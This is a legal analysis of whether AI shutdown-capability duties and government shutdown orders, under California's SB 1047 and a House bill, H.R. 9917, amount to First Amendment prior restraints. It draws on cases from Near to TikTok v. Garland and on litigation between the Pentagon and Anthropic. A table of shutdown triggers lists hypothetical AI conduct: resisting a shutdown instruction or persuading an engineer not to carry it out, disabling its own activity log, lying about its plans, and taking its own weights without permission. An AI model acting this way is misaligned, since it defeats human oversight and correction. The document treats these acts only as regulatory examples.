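Salib's "bona fide" standard uses the language of *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had barred from the country. The Court accepted that their First Amendment interests were at stake but ruled for the government, which had given a legitimate reason for keeping him out. Users could answer that *Mandel* was an immigration case, and judges defer to the government on immigration far more than they usually do. The Court showed no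 such deference in *Lamont*.

A harder objection comes from *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), in which consumers successfully challenged a ban on advertising drug prices. The Court said that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". Some pharmacists wanted to advertise, and humans had written the propaganda in *Lamont*. Mark and Scher similarly argue that the crash of a tree falling in a forest does not become speech just because somebody hears it.

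If a model is like a foreign speaker without rights, as Salib suggests, Americans still have an interest in hearing what it says. If Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison are right that a model produces no speech at all, users may have no speech to receive. But the no-speech view is hard to reconcile with the reasons for protecting listeners. A person who reads a clear explanation of a new tax law learns the same thing whether a human or a model wrote it, and a government that wanted to keep people uninformed would have the same motive to suppress either one.

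In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media sites, where people both speak and listen. The Court did so even though it assumed that only intermediate scrutiny applied. North Carolina had prosecuted Lester Packingham under the law after he posted on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The case would be most useful to someone whose AI account was suspended by a company on government orders. It fits a full shutdown less well, because the North Carolina law kept Packingham off many major websites, while shutting down one model would leave its users free to use others.

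Users would also need standing to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court required listeners to have a "concrete, specific connection" to the speaker. A subscriber who used the model every day would have a better case for standing than someone who thought the public should have access to it.

Cases on the right to receive information could give users standing to challenge a shutdown, but they would not make the shutdown a prior restraint. The bookstore's customers in *Arcara* also had a right to receive books, and the Supreme Court still allowed New York to close the store.

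### Which rulings would end the objection

A ruling on source code or weights could not end the prior restraint objection, because a developer could still claim protection for the outputs, but rulings on the other two candidates could end it.

| Candidate | Ruling that would end the objection | Ruling that would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | None; a shutdown does not stop anyone from publishing code | Any |
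| Weights | None; outputs could have protection of their own | Any |
| Running the model | It is the operation of a machine, separate from the text it produces | It is part of creating speech, like operating a printing press |
| Outputs | They are not speech for anyone, or users have only the weak interest that Salib describes | They are the protected speech of developers or users, or users have a full right to receive them |

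If a court treated running a model as operating a machine, it could still review the shutdown as an incidental burden on users' speech. Only a ruling that outputs are not speech for anyone would remove the First Amendment from the case. A ruling that the developer has no speech rights of its own would not be enough if the court followed Conway and let the developer assert its users' rights. If a court held that outputs are fully protected speech, the developer would still have to show that the shutdown was more like the injunction in *Near* than the closure in *Arcara*.

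## Whether a duty to be able to shut down restrains anyone before it is used

A prior restraint forbids communications in advance, which a shutdown-capability duty does not do by itself. After a developer installs an off switch, the model still answers users' questions as it did before. Even if a court agreed that the model's outputs are fully protected speech, the developer might still struggle to identify any outputs that the duty had stopped.

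Opponents can answer that a power may affect speech before anyone uses it, and that a company without the required switch may be unable to offer its model. Federal law already imposes comparable duties on broadcasters, which must be able to turn off their transmitters, and on telephone companies, which must be able to tap their customers' lines.

### The transmitter rule

The people who control a radio or television station's transmitter "must have the capability to turn the transmitter off at all times", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If they work remotely, their control system must provide this ability continuously, or they must have another way to end transmission within three minutes. The Federal Communications Commission licenses broadcasters, and the FCC (2012) edition of its rules has the same wording.

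The rule also requires a station to go off the air within three minutes if its operation threatens life or property or is likely to seriously disrupt other stations, and within three hours for lesser faults, such as excessive power that causes no harmful interference. In both cases it can stay on the air if it reduces its power enough to eliminate the excess radiation. A station can run unattended with an automatic system that takes it off the air after a malfunction.

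None of these conditions concerns what the station broadcasts. The FCC does regulate some content. For example, its hoax rule prohibits stations from knowingly broadcasting false reports of a crime or catastrophe that foreseeably cause substantial public harm, but the rule does not require them to turn off their transmitters.

The transmitter rule is probably the closest existing equivalent to a shutdown-capability duty, because it requires a business that deals in speech to keep an off switch. A radio station does not seem censored just because its engineer can reach the switch. But broadcasters need a government license, and the Supreme Court has allowed more regulation of broadcasting than of newspapers because frequencies are scarce. AI developers use no scarce frequencies. The Court's leading prior restraint decisions also do not concern the transmitter rule, so a government lawyer could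 cite the rule as an example but not as a precedent.

### The wiretap law

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, requires telephone carriers to be able to isolate a customer's calls and let the government intercept them "pursuant to a court order or other lawful authorization", but it does not supply that authorization. To listen to a conversation, the police generally need a warrant under an older law. An employee of the carrier must also take part in activating any interception on its switching premises. A carrier could therefore comply with CALEA for years without anyone intercepting a call.

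In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), industry associations and privacy groups challenged six capabilities that the FCC required carriers to provide under the law. They argued that the FCC had exceeded its authority, neglected privacy and failed to control costs. The D.C. Circuit rejected four of the requirements and upheld the other two.

One requirement the D.C. Circuit rejected covered every digit a customer dialed after a call connected. Some of those digits are telephone numbers, but others are bank account or prescription numbers, and the FCC had not explained how it would protect them. The court ruled without waiting for the police to misuse the capability. But it relied on CALEA's instructions about privacy and cost, and a shutdown law might not contain similar ones.

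The challengers do not seem to have called the duty a prior restraint. EPIC's *Brief of Petitioners* (2000), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center filed with two other civil liberties groups, lists four issues. They concern the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, CALEA and the wiretap statute, but not the First Amendment.

A later challenge also left the speech question open. The D.C. Circuit (2006) upheld an FCC decision that extended CALEA to broadband and internet telephone providers. The vote was two to one, and the judges disagreed about the statutory term "telecommunications carrier", according to *DC Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

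CALEA is therefore a useful model for writing a capability duty, but it provides no ruling that such a duty is consistent with the First Amendment. The absence of a prior restraint claim is also weak evidence for that conclusion, because a wiretap raises privacy fears but lets the conversation continue, whereas a shutdown would end it.

In 2000, the industry groups also argued that it would make no sense for Congress to require a capability that the surveillance laws did not authorize the government to use. The D.C. Circuit found this interesting but not enough to settle what CALEA meant. The argument could come up again in an AI case, because H.R. 9917 has a similar mismatch between the capability it requires and the orders it authorizes. A company would have to be able to suspend an account that risked violating its terms of service, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an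 order only after a covered incident. An opponent would ask why the government wants companies to prepare for something it cannot yet order.

### Fear of an unused power

The government's best precedent against that kind of suspicion is the Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The Army had helped local authorities control riots in 1967 and 1968, and it began collecting information about political activity that might lead to more disorder. Much of it came from news reports and public meetings. The Army circulated the information among military posts and stored it in a computer data bank in Maryland.

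A group of activists sued, arguing that the system's existence discouraged people from exercising their First Amendment rights. They did not allege that the Army had taken any specific action against them. Their lawyer told the trial judge they feared that in some future disorder the Army would arrive with a "list of troublemakers" and put people in military prisons.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the courts could not hear the claim. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a subjective "chill" was no substitute for "specific present objective harm" or a specific threat of future harm. The activists' lawyer had weakened their case by admitting that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves and saying that they represented millions of less courageous Americans. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, thought the activists' right to sue was too obvious for serious argument.

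AI users who object to an unused off switch would be in much the same position as the activists in *Laird*. A user might avoid asking a model about protest tactics for fear that an official could someday have the account suspended. Under *Laird*, that fear would probably not give the user standing to sue without a specific threat of harm.

A developer would have a better chance of being heard. In *Laird*, the Supreme Court distinguished earlier cases in which the challenged power was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" and the person suing was subject to it. One of these was *Lamont*, the case about communist mail. A developer under a shutdown-capability duty must build and pay for that capability and faces penalties for failure, so *Laird* would probably not keep that developer out of court.

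Winning the case would be harder, because the law in *Lamont* interfered with speech as soon as the Post Office held someone's mail, whereas an unused switch does not interfere with any conversation. But *Laird* does not establish that unused powers are constitutional. The Court called its conclusion "a narrow one" and expressed no view on whether the Army's activities were proper.

### Pressure from officials

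A developer could argue that the switch helps officials pressure the company. An official who dislikes a model's answers about an election might call the company and mention the Secretary's shutdown power. The developer might then retrain the model, and nobody outside the company would know why. *Bantam Books*, the case about warnings to booksellers, shows that courts can find a restraint without a formal order.

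The commission in *Bantam Books* had sent warnings. A developer with evidence of a similar warning from an official would have a strong claim against that official. A developer that only feared one would be asking a court to strike down the shutdown duty because someone might misuse the switch, and a court could strike down almost any regulatory power on that ground.

Developers of hosted models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did after the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. A duty to be able to shut everything down would add little to the leverage officials already have over companies like Anthropic.

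The more precise controls in H.R. 9917 might add more restraint, because suspending one journalist's account might not make headlines the way shutting down a popular model would. The ability to suspend single accounts would appeal to a court that wanted the least disruptive response to an incident, but it would also make quiet censorship easier. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a written order, and notice to the user, for every suspension the government requests. The bill's notice requirement covers only formal orders, not informal requests.

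Courts have sometimes let speakers challenge a power before anyone uses it against them. Mark and Scher cite *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), in which the Supreme Court described a licensing law as a prior restraint that "may result in censorship". The newspaper was able to challenge the mayor's discretion over newsrack permits without first applying for one. The precedent would help a developer that needed an official's permission to release a model, but it would help much less against a duty that the developer could satisfy without anyone's approval.

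### Building the switch before release

The timing of SB 1047's off-switch requirement, which had to be met before training began, is by itself a weak argument that the bill imposed a prior restraint. An opponent could say that the timing made later speech depend on meeting a government condition, as a license does. But a newspaper has to install fire exits before it can use a new building, and that requirement does not become a prior restraint just because it comes before the first issue.

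Under a licensing system, an official can refuse permission before an activity begins. SB 1047 would have let a developer begin training without the state's approval of its shutdown switch, once it had built the switch, written its safety protocol and met the bill's other requirements. The state could have sued later if it thought the switch was inadequate.

H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would generally apply later in a model's life. It covers a company only if "such technology" earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to one particular model, the bill might not cover a new model at launch, because the model would have no earnings from the previous year. If it refers to all of a company's covered AI technology, an established company would need the switch from a new model's first day. The first reading would make the bill less of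 a barrier to release but would also leave the newest models outside the law when their developers know least about them.

California's November 2026 recommendations could lead to a stricter system because they would have developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models. A developer could do this by publishing test results or letting an auditor watch a drill. But if a developer could not release a model until a state official accepted the demonstration, the capability duty would become a licensing scheme, and Mark and Scher would expect courts to require the usual safeguards.

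### Open weights

The hardest case for a capability duty is a model whose developer wants to publish the weights, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The developer could distribute software that runs the model only with permission from the developer's servers, but anyone with the weights could run them with different software. A license requiring users to stop on request would not solve the problem either, because it would depend on their cooperation.

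Suppose a statute required developers to be able to stop every copy of a covered model, wherever it was running. A developer that published its weights would fall out of compliance as soon as a stranger downloaded them, and no technical fix could restore compliance. It could comply only by keeping the weights private. Under *Near*, a court would look at the statute's operation and effect, so it would have good reason to treat the statute as a ban on publishing the weights of covered models, even if the text never mentioned publication.

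A ban on release is not automatically a prior restraint on speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. If they are right, the developer's claimed right to publish them would fail. The government could also rely on *Corley*, the DVD-decryption case, and argue that the statute targets what a model can do once nobody can turn it off.

The developer's best reply would be that a ban would stop researchers from communicating by sharing weights. If a court agreed that the First Amendment protects this exchange, the rule for all copies would be harder to defend than a licensing system. Mark and Scher warn that outright prohibitions on developing AI would come close to classic prior restraints if the First Amendment protects that development. A licensing law at least lets a developer apply for permission and can survive a challenge if its procedures are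 good, but the rule for all copies would offer no license.

The government's argument is also stronger because nobody can recall published weights, so it has to act before release or not at all. Mark and Scher discuss *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was valid. That case concerned a specific article about a weapon whose destructive power was well known, but a rule for all copies would cover any model above a cost or computing threshold, including one that nobody had found dangerous.

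Mark and Scher also see a parallel with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. They argue that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities could help dangerous groups overcome limits on their resources, just as the Court thought seemingly peaceful support could help terrorist organizations. That would be a serious argument for restricting a model that can help design a biological weapon, but it would not justify restricting every expensive model.

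### How the bills treat uncontrolled copies

As passed, SB 1047 required shutdown capability only for copies "controlled by a developer", so a company could have published its weights and still complied with that requirement. The bill's separate ban on unreasonable risk could still have prevented publication, but the state would have had to argue that the particular model was too dangerous to release. It could not have relied on the fact that developers can't shut down downloaded copies.

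H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is less clear. It probably doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights for download, unless a court treats downloading as an "other similar mechanism" to hosted access. But many companies could publish a model's weights and also sell hosted access to it. Such a company would be covered if it earned enough, and the exemption for non-commercial use would not exempt it.

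The bill would then require that company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity" and to shut the technology down. This most naturally means that the company must be able to control its own service. But the bill lacks SB 1047's explicit limit to copies under the developer's control, so the Secretary could try to interpret "shut down such technology" as including downloaded copies. The company would then have to choose between publishing weights and complying with the rule.

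The Secretary's annual update of the definitions could also change which developers are covered. An agency can sometimes bring a new technology under an older capability duty, as the FCC did when it extended CALEA to broadband, although the FCC relied on specific wording that allowed this. A developer deciding whether to publish weights under H.R. 9917 would have to consider next year's definition as well as this year's.

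| Rule | Copies the developer must be able to stop | Can it publish weights and comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rule for all copies | Every copy, including downloads | No |
| SB 1047 | Copies under the developer's control | Yes, unless the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| H.R. 9917 | Not stated precisely; most naturally, the company's own service | Probably, unless the Secretary adopts a broader rule |

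### When the duty becomes a bar on release

The most important drafting choice is therefore whether the duty covers only the copies a developer controls. Lawmakers who worry about downloaded copies can place a separate duty on the companies that run them, as SB 1047 partly did with cluster operators. A cloud company can stop a copy on its own machines even if the original developer cannot. This separate duty would not cover someone who ran a model on private hardware, but it would leave the developer free to publish.

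A duty can also become a bar on release if it demands more than current technology can provide. If a rule required developers to guarantee that no future model could evade its off switch, it might keep even a hosted model off the market, because no developer could honestly give that guarantee. Congress dealt with a similar problem in CALEA. Carriers could ask for more time if compliance was not reasonably achievable, and a court could enforce the duty only if compliance was achievable or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. A carrier could introduce a new service even if there were no technical standards for it. The law also gave police agencies no power to dictate a specific design or prohibit a new feature.

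H.R. 9917 has no comparable protections beyond its 30-day grace period for minor violations and technical defects. Its penalties could also make prolonged noncompliance unaffordable. At the maximum of $2 million a day, a company that lacked the required switch for a year could owe $730 million, more than the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill. The maximum under CALEA was $10,000 a day when the D.C. Circuit considered it in 2000. A cautious company might withdraw its model even if the actual penalty was likely to be lower.

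Whether the duty restrains anyone before a shutdown would also depend on the remedy a court chose. If the Justice Department sued under H.R. 9917, a judge could order the company to build the switch by a deadline and let the model keep running in the meantime. A judge could instead forbid the company to launch the model until the switch worked. The second order would keep the model's outputs from the public even though no incident had occurred. The government could still defend that order as a safety measure, like closing a theater until it has working fire exits, but it could no longer argue that the duty had stopped nothing.

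## What sets off a shutdown, and whether the law singles out speakers

When a company must stop a model, the reason matters more than the existence of the switch. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arcara* decision, a closure gets First Amendment review only if expressive conduct led to it or the law inevitably singled out people engaged in expression. An AI developer would try to show that its shutdown met one of these conditions, and could also argue that officials had used a neutral law as a pretext for punishing its speech.

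### What a model does and what it writes

A trigger is the event or finding that permits or requires a shutdown. Triggers are hard to sort into conduct and speech because a language model acts by producing text. An agent deletes a company's files, for example, by writing a command. A workable test is whether the harm depends on a person reading the output and believing or using it. Under this test, a deletion command counts as conduct because it removes the files even if nobody reads it, while a recipe for nerve gas counts as speech because it is dangerous only if somebody follows it.

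The same trigger can cover both kinds of harm, as these examples show.

| Trigger | Example of conduct | Example of speech | Would expressive conduct lead to the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model resists a lawful shutdown instruction (H.R. 9917) | It blocks the command | It talks an engineer out of carrying out the instruction | Rarely |
| Unintended conduct causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (H.R. 9917) | An agent disables a hospital's equipment | A chatbot gives patients fatal advice | Depends on how the harm happened |
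| A model conceals something from monitoring (H.R. 9917) | It turns off its own activity log | It lies about its plans | Rarely; the text is mostly evidence |
| Loss of control (H.R. 9917) | It gets access to its own weights without permission | It steers users toward a political candidate against its developer's wishes | Sometimes |
| Critical harm (SB 1047) | It attacks a power grid | It explains how to make a biological weapon | Often for weapons, rarely for attacks by the model itself |
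| A user breaks the law or the terms of service (H.R. 9917) | The user has an agent break into a bank | The user writes a libel, or campaign slogans that the terms prohibit | Often |

Speech could trigger even the clause on deaths and damage, which looks like the safest for the government because it requires serious harm. A model could do $100 million in damage by writing a false news story that wrecks a company's share price. Investors would lose money because they believed the story, so a shutdown on that ground would look much more like *Near* than like *Arcara*.

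Concealment raises a milder problem, since an official may have to read a model's answers to prove that it lied. But reading a text to find out what happened, as investigators do with a fraudster's emails, is different from objecting to its message. The government's position would be weaker if its only evidence of a hidden "intention" were a story or an opinion the model had written for a user.

Loss of control is the least predictable of the four incidents in the U.S. House of Representatives bill because it covers any unintended goal. A chatbot that began to favor one party's candidates would arguably qualify. Its developer might not want to claim those opinions as its own, but users could say they had a right to read them. A judge would be very reluctant to let a cabinet secretary treat a political opinion as a malfunction.

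A user's breach of the terms of service would not by itself justify an order, but it could get the user suspended. A private company can ban campaign slogans on its service because the First Amendment restricts only the government, but the Secretary could not adopt that rule directly. If the Secretary used the company's terms to pick out a user for suspension, the user would have a good argument that the government was enforcing a speech rule it had no power to make.

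### Weapons instructions

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the most useful precedent on dangerous instructions. The plaintiffs challenged the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations because they wanted to give some of these groups training and expert advice, including on how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the law regulated conduct. The Court agreed that it mostly did, but said the conduct in this case consisted of communicating a message, so it applied strict scrutiny and found that the law satisfied it.

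In *Chiles*, the conversion therapy case, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Holder* and *Cohen v. California* (1971). California had charged Paul Cohen with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. People usually disturb the peace by brawling or making noise, but Cohen only displayed words. The Court drew from these cases the rule that courts ask whether a law regulates speech "in the case at hand", whatever it regulates in other cases.

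NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, reads *Chiles* as the end of a "labeling game" in which states call speech conduct. That reading goes a little too far for AI, because the decision still allows incidental burdens on speech, and "conduct" is an accurate label for a break-in at another company. But under *Chiles*, the government could not win a case about weapons instructions just by pointing out that most shutdowns would follow break-ins.

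Suppose California had enacted SB 1047 and sued to stop the release of a model because it could explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The state would use the model's answers as evidence, and would be worried about what readers might learn from them. Under *Holder* and *Chiles*, a court that accepted those answers as protected speech would probably treat the case as content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

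California could reply that the answers were part of a crime. *Chiles* allows restrictions on speech that is closely tied to unlawful conduct, such as speech promoting the sale of contraband. That might include a model's step-by-step help to a user who had announced an attack. SB 1047's release ban would have applied earlier, when there was only an unreasonable risk that somebody would use the model this way. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court looked for "a close causal connection" to a separate unlawful act, which would be difficult to show before anybody had asked the model for help.

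The state could also accept strict scrutiny and try to win anyway, as the federal government did in *Holder*. Preventing a biological attack is at least as compelling as preventing support for terrorists. But a ban on release would be harder to defend than the law in *Holder* because it would stop the model's answers to everyone on every subject. The *Holder* law covered only speech coordinated with foreign groups or directed by them, and the speaker had to know that they were terrorist organizations. People could still praise the groups on their own.

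A court applying strict scrutiny would therefore ask whether the developer could train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, or block the answers with a filter. California would probably lose if those measures worked, but it would have a much better case for keeping the whole model off the market if users could easily get around them. The result might depend more on the engineering evidence than on which precedent the court follows.

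The government would gain little by pointing out that people could use a different model. Colorado similarly argued in *Chiles* that the counselor could still criticize the law, write papers and send clients to someone without a state license. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted all of that but still ruled for her. Courts can excuse a burden unrelated to content because other outlets exist, as in *Arcara*, but they cannot excuse censorship on that ground.

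### A tax on ink and a threshold for computing power

Even if a model's conduct sets off the shutdown, a developer could argue that the law singles out speakers. The leading case is *Minneapolis Star*, in which a newspaper defeated Minnesota's tax on paper and ink even though buying ink expresses nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court also accepted in that case, as it recalled in *Arcara*, that newspapers must obey ordinary economic laws, such as antitrust and minimum-wage rules.

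A developer would compare computing power to a newspaper's ink. H.R. 9917 covers AI systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and many systems that expensive are general-purpose language models. The bill's $500 million revenue threshold would spare small developers, much as a tax on large ink purchases spares small newspapers. So a law that never mentions speech could fall mainly on a few companies whose products answer questions and write documents.

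The comparison with Minnesota's ink tax is limited in two ways. First, the bill's definition of an AI system does not require it to produce text, so software that drives cars or designs drugs would count if it was expensive enough. Second, Minnesota could have raised the same money by taxing businesses of every kind, since ink is no more suitable for taxation than lumber, but lawmakers who worry about AI agents attacking power grids cannot address that risk by regulating businesses in general.

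The computing threshold is easier to defend on this ground than the revenue threshold. Expensive training is a rough sign that a model may be very capable, but a company's sales are a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A startup with a powerful new model and no customers would be exempt. The best explanation for the revenue threshold is probably the cost of compliance, since the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the Secretary to consider burdens on small businesses when updating the definitions. The Secretary must also consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, and neither factor depends on a company's opinions.

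### *TikTok v. Garland*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closest recent case, because it concerned a law that threatened to shut down a service used by more than 170 million Americans. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is subject to Chinese laws that require it to assist China's intelligence work. Congress made it illegal to provide services that distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of it. The statute named both companies and gave ByteDance 270 days to comply. TikTok said it could not arrange a sale in that time, so the law amounted to a ban, and the government did not dispute this.

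The Court first considered whether the First Amendment applied at all. It quoted *Arcara* on laws aimed at nonexpressive activity that "impose a disproportionate burden" on people engaged in protected expression, and thought TikTok's complaint came closest to this. But it saw reasons to doubt that the Amendment applied, because the law concerned control by a foreign adversary and several causal steps separated that control from any effect on speech. The Court admitted that it had never set out a clear framework for such cases, declined to supply one, and assumed, without deciding, that First Amendment scrutiny applied.

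On that assumption the Court chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law unanimously. Several of its reasons bear on AI:

- **Content.** The government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, which had nothing to do with what anyone posted. TikTok could not escape the law by changing what appeared on the app.
- **Special treatment.** A law may treat one speaker differently if some special characteristic of that speaker justifies it. Here the characteristic was a foreign adversary's ability to use the app to gather data on a huge scale.
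- **Fit.** The ban was conditional and would end if ByteDance gave up control, and Congress did not have to prefer milder measures such as disclosure rules.
- **Gaps.** Congress could address TikTok without regulating every other app that collects data.

Congress also worried that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. TikTok argued that this was an objection to content and tainted the whole law. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide which test applies when a law has both content-based and content-neutral justifications, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

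Most of this helps the government defend a shutdown law. A developer cannot avoid a shutdown for hacking by changing its model's opinions, so that trigger looks neutral in the way the Court described. But a developer could avoid a shutdown for weapons instructions by training the model to refuse, which suggests that the burden of that trigger depends on content. The ability to carry out cyberattacks with little human help is plausibly a special characteristic of the largest models. And if Congress can start with TikTok, it can probably start with companies that earn $500 million, even if smaller ones pose some of the same risks.

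Free-speech groups had urged the Court to view the law differently. FIRE's *TikTok v. Garland* calls the law a prior restraint and describes the ban as the first in the country's history on "an entire medium of communications." The Court upheld the law without discussing prior restraint. It did not rule that the doctrine was irrelevant, but a developer would have to explain why stopping one AI model calls for a stricter test than effectively closing TikTok did.

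The developer's best answer is that the Court deliberately limited its decision. It ruled a week after hearing the case, urged caution about new technology, and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would require "a distinct inquiry". An American AI company is not controlled by a foreign adversary. TikTok could also have kept operating under a new owner, whereas H.R. 9917 does not specify what a company must do to have an order lifted. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was impressed that officials had spent years negotiating with TikTok over alternatives, but the Secretary could order a shutdown without negotiating.

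The justices also disagreed about issues that would matter in an AI case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied. Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral, though he thought it served a compelling interest and was suitably tailored. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* describes both the rule on disproportionate burdens and the rule that laws burdening expression incidentally usually face less scrutiny. The Court did not explain how the two rules fit together. Bangert (2025), in *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine*, concludes that content-neutral national security laws may survive even when they greatly affect the ability of AI-powered platforms "to speak at all". That seems right if the government has a record to support its fears.

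A developer that proved that the law singles out speakers would probably get intermediate scrutiny, which is more than the bookstore got in *Arcara*. It would not automatically get the presumption of invalidity that applies to prior restraints. In *Minneapolis Star*, the speakers won without showing that anyone had forbidden them to publish.

### Pretext

Officials can still use a neutral law to target a particular company. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted to let New York close the bookstore in *Arcara*, but she wrote separately, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, to address this kind of misuse. She wrote that a case would "clearly implicate First Amendment concerns" if a city used a nuisance law to close a store because it disliked the books, or because of the effects it expected a seller of such books to have on the neighborhood. The record contained no sign of either motive, and the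 owners had not raised the issue at trial.

Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, did not think this was enough protection. He called the burden of proving selective prosecution "heavy" and doubted that a store could get a ruling promptly. Meanwhile, a city could get rid of books it disliked without proving them obscene. His objection applies with some force to AI, because a company may have to obey a shutdown order for months before a court determines the official's real motive.

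H.R. 9917 would make selective enforcement fairly easy. In a case over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model Claude, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models, including Claude, can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). If every large model sometimes does this, an official who reads the bill's loss-of-control clause broadly could find a covered incident at almost any company and choose which one to order offline. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic incident reports from disclosure under freedom of information laws, so a company that suspected it was being singled out could have trouble finding out whether its competitors had reported similar incidents without being ordered offline.

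### The Anthropic dispute

That litigation is the best available evidence on whether officials might misuse a power over AI companies. It began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

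Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Earlier, while the usage restrictions were in place, the government had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

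As Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, the Pentagon designated it under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation within a month and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, that it had denied the company due process, and that the designation violated the statute.

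The judge relied on what officials had said and done at the time. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after the military installed them. Anthropic had no such access, and the government backed away from the claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. The judge also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after designating it.

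The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute, upholding that designation by two votes to one on September 25 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. Anthropic had also argued in that case that the designation was unconstitutional, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

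Neither designation stopped the public from using Claude, and the judge in California emphasized that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But if the California findings stand, officials used a national security power against an AI company at least partly because they disliked what it said. The government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In June, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. No court appears to have found that order retaliatory, but the sequence shows why a company on bad terms with an administration would worry about a broad shutdown power.

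### Policing pretext case by case

Defenders of a shutdown law would say the California ruling shows that judicial review works, because the company sued, a judge examined the evidence, and the retaliation failed. Officials can also abuse tax audits, building inspections and antitrust investigations, and courts stop the abuse rather than strike down the tax code. In *Arcara*, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise upheld the nuisance law and left pretext for cases with evidence of it.

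That answers a facial challenge well, but it is less reassuring to a company that has just received an order. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, although it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court promised to work quickly and ruled more than five months later. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that even after a California ruling against the government, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". A company can more easily survive five months without a military contract than five months with its main product switched off.

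The officials in this dispute also left unusually good evidence of their motive. They attacked the company in public, threatened it in a meeting with its executives and then kept negotiating with it. A more careful official could wait until the model next did something unintended and cite only that incident. The company would then have to explain a real incident and prove a hidden motive. If a court borrowed the reasoning TikTok proposed, the government could win by showing that it would have issued the same order without that motive.

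Congress could make such cases easier to judge by narrowing the loss-of-control clause to specific acts, such as unauthorized access to weights or computer systems. It could also require the Secretary to explain in each order how the government has treated similar incidents at other companies. An official could still act in bad faith, but a judge could compare the order with the listed acts and the earlier incidents.

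## When the government itself orders the shutdown

An opponent of a shutdown order, unlike an opponent of a shutdown-capability duty, doesn't have to explain how an unused switch restrains anybody. An order under H.R. 9917 would fit most of the definition of a prior restraint in *Alexander*, because an official would be telling a named company to stop running a model from then on. The company would still have to persuade a court that the order forbids communications and does not merely stop a machine.

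The Pentagon Papers case shows the difference between having a power and using it. The government had classified its history of the Vietnam War before *The New York Times* obtained it, but the classification alone did not stop the newspaper from printing. As Mark and Scher point out, the restraint began only when the government asked a court to forbid publication.

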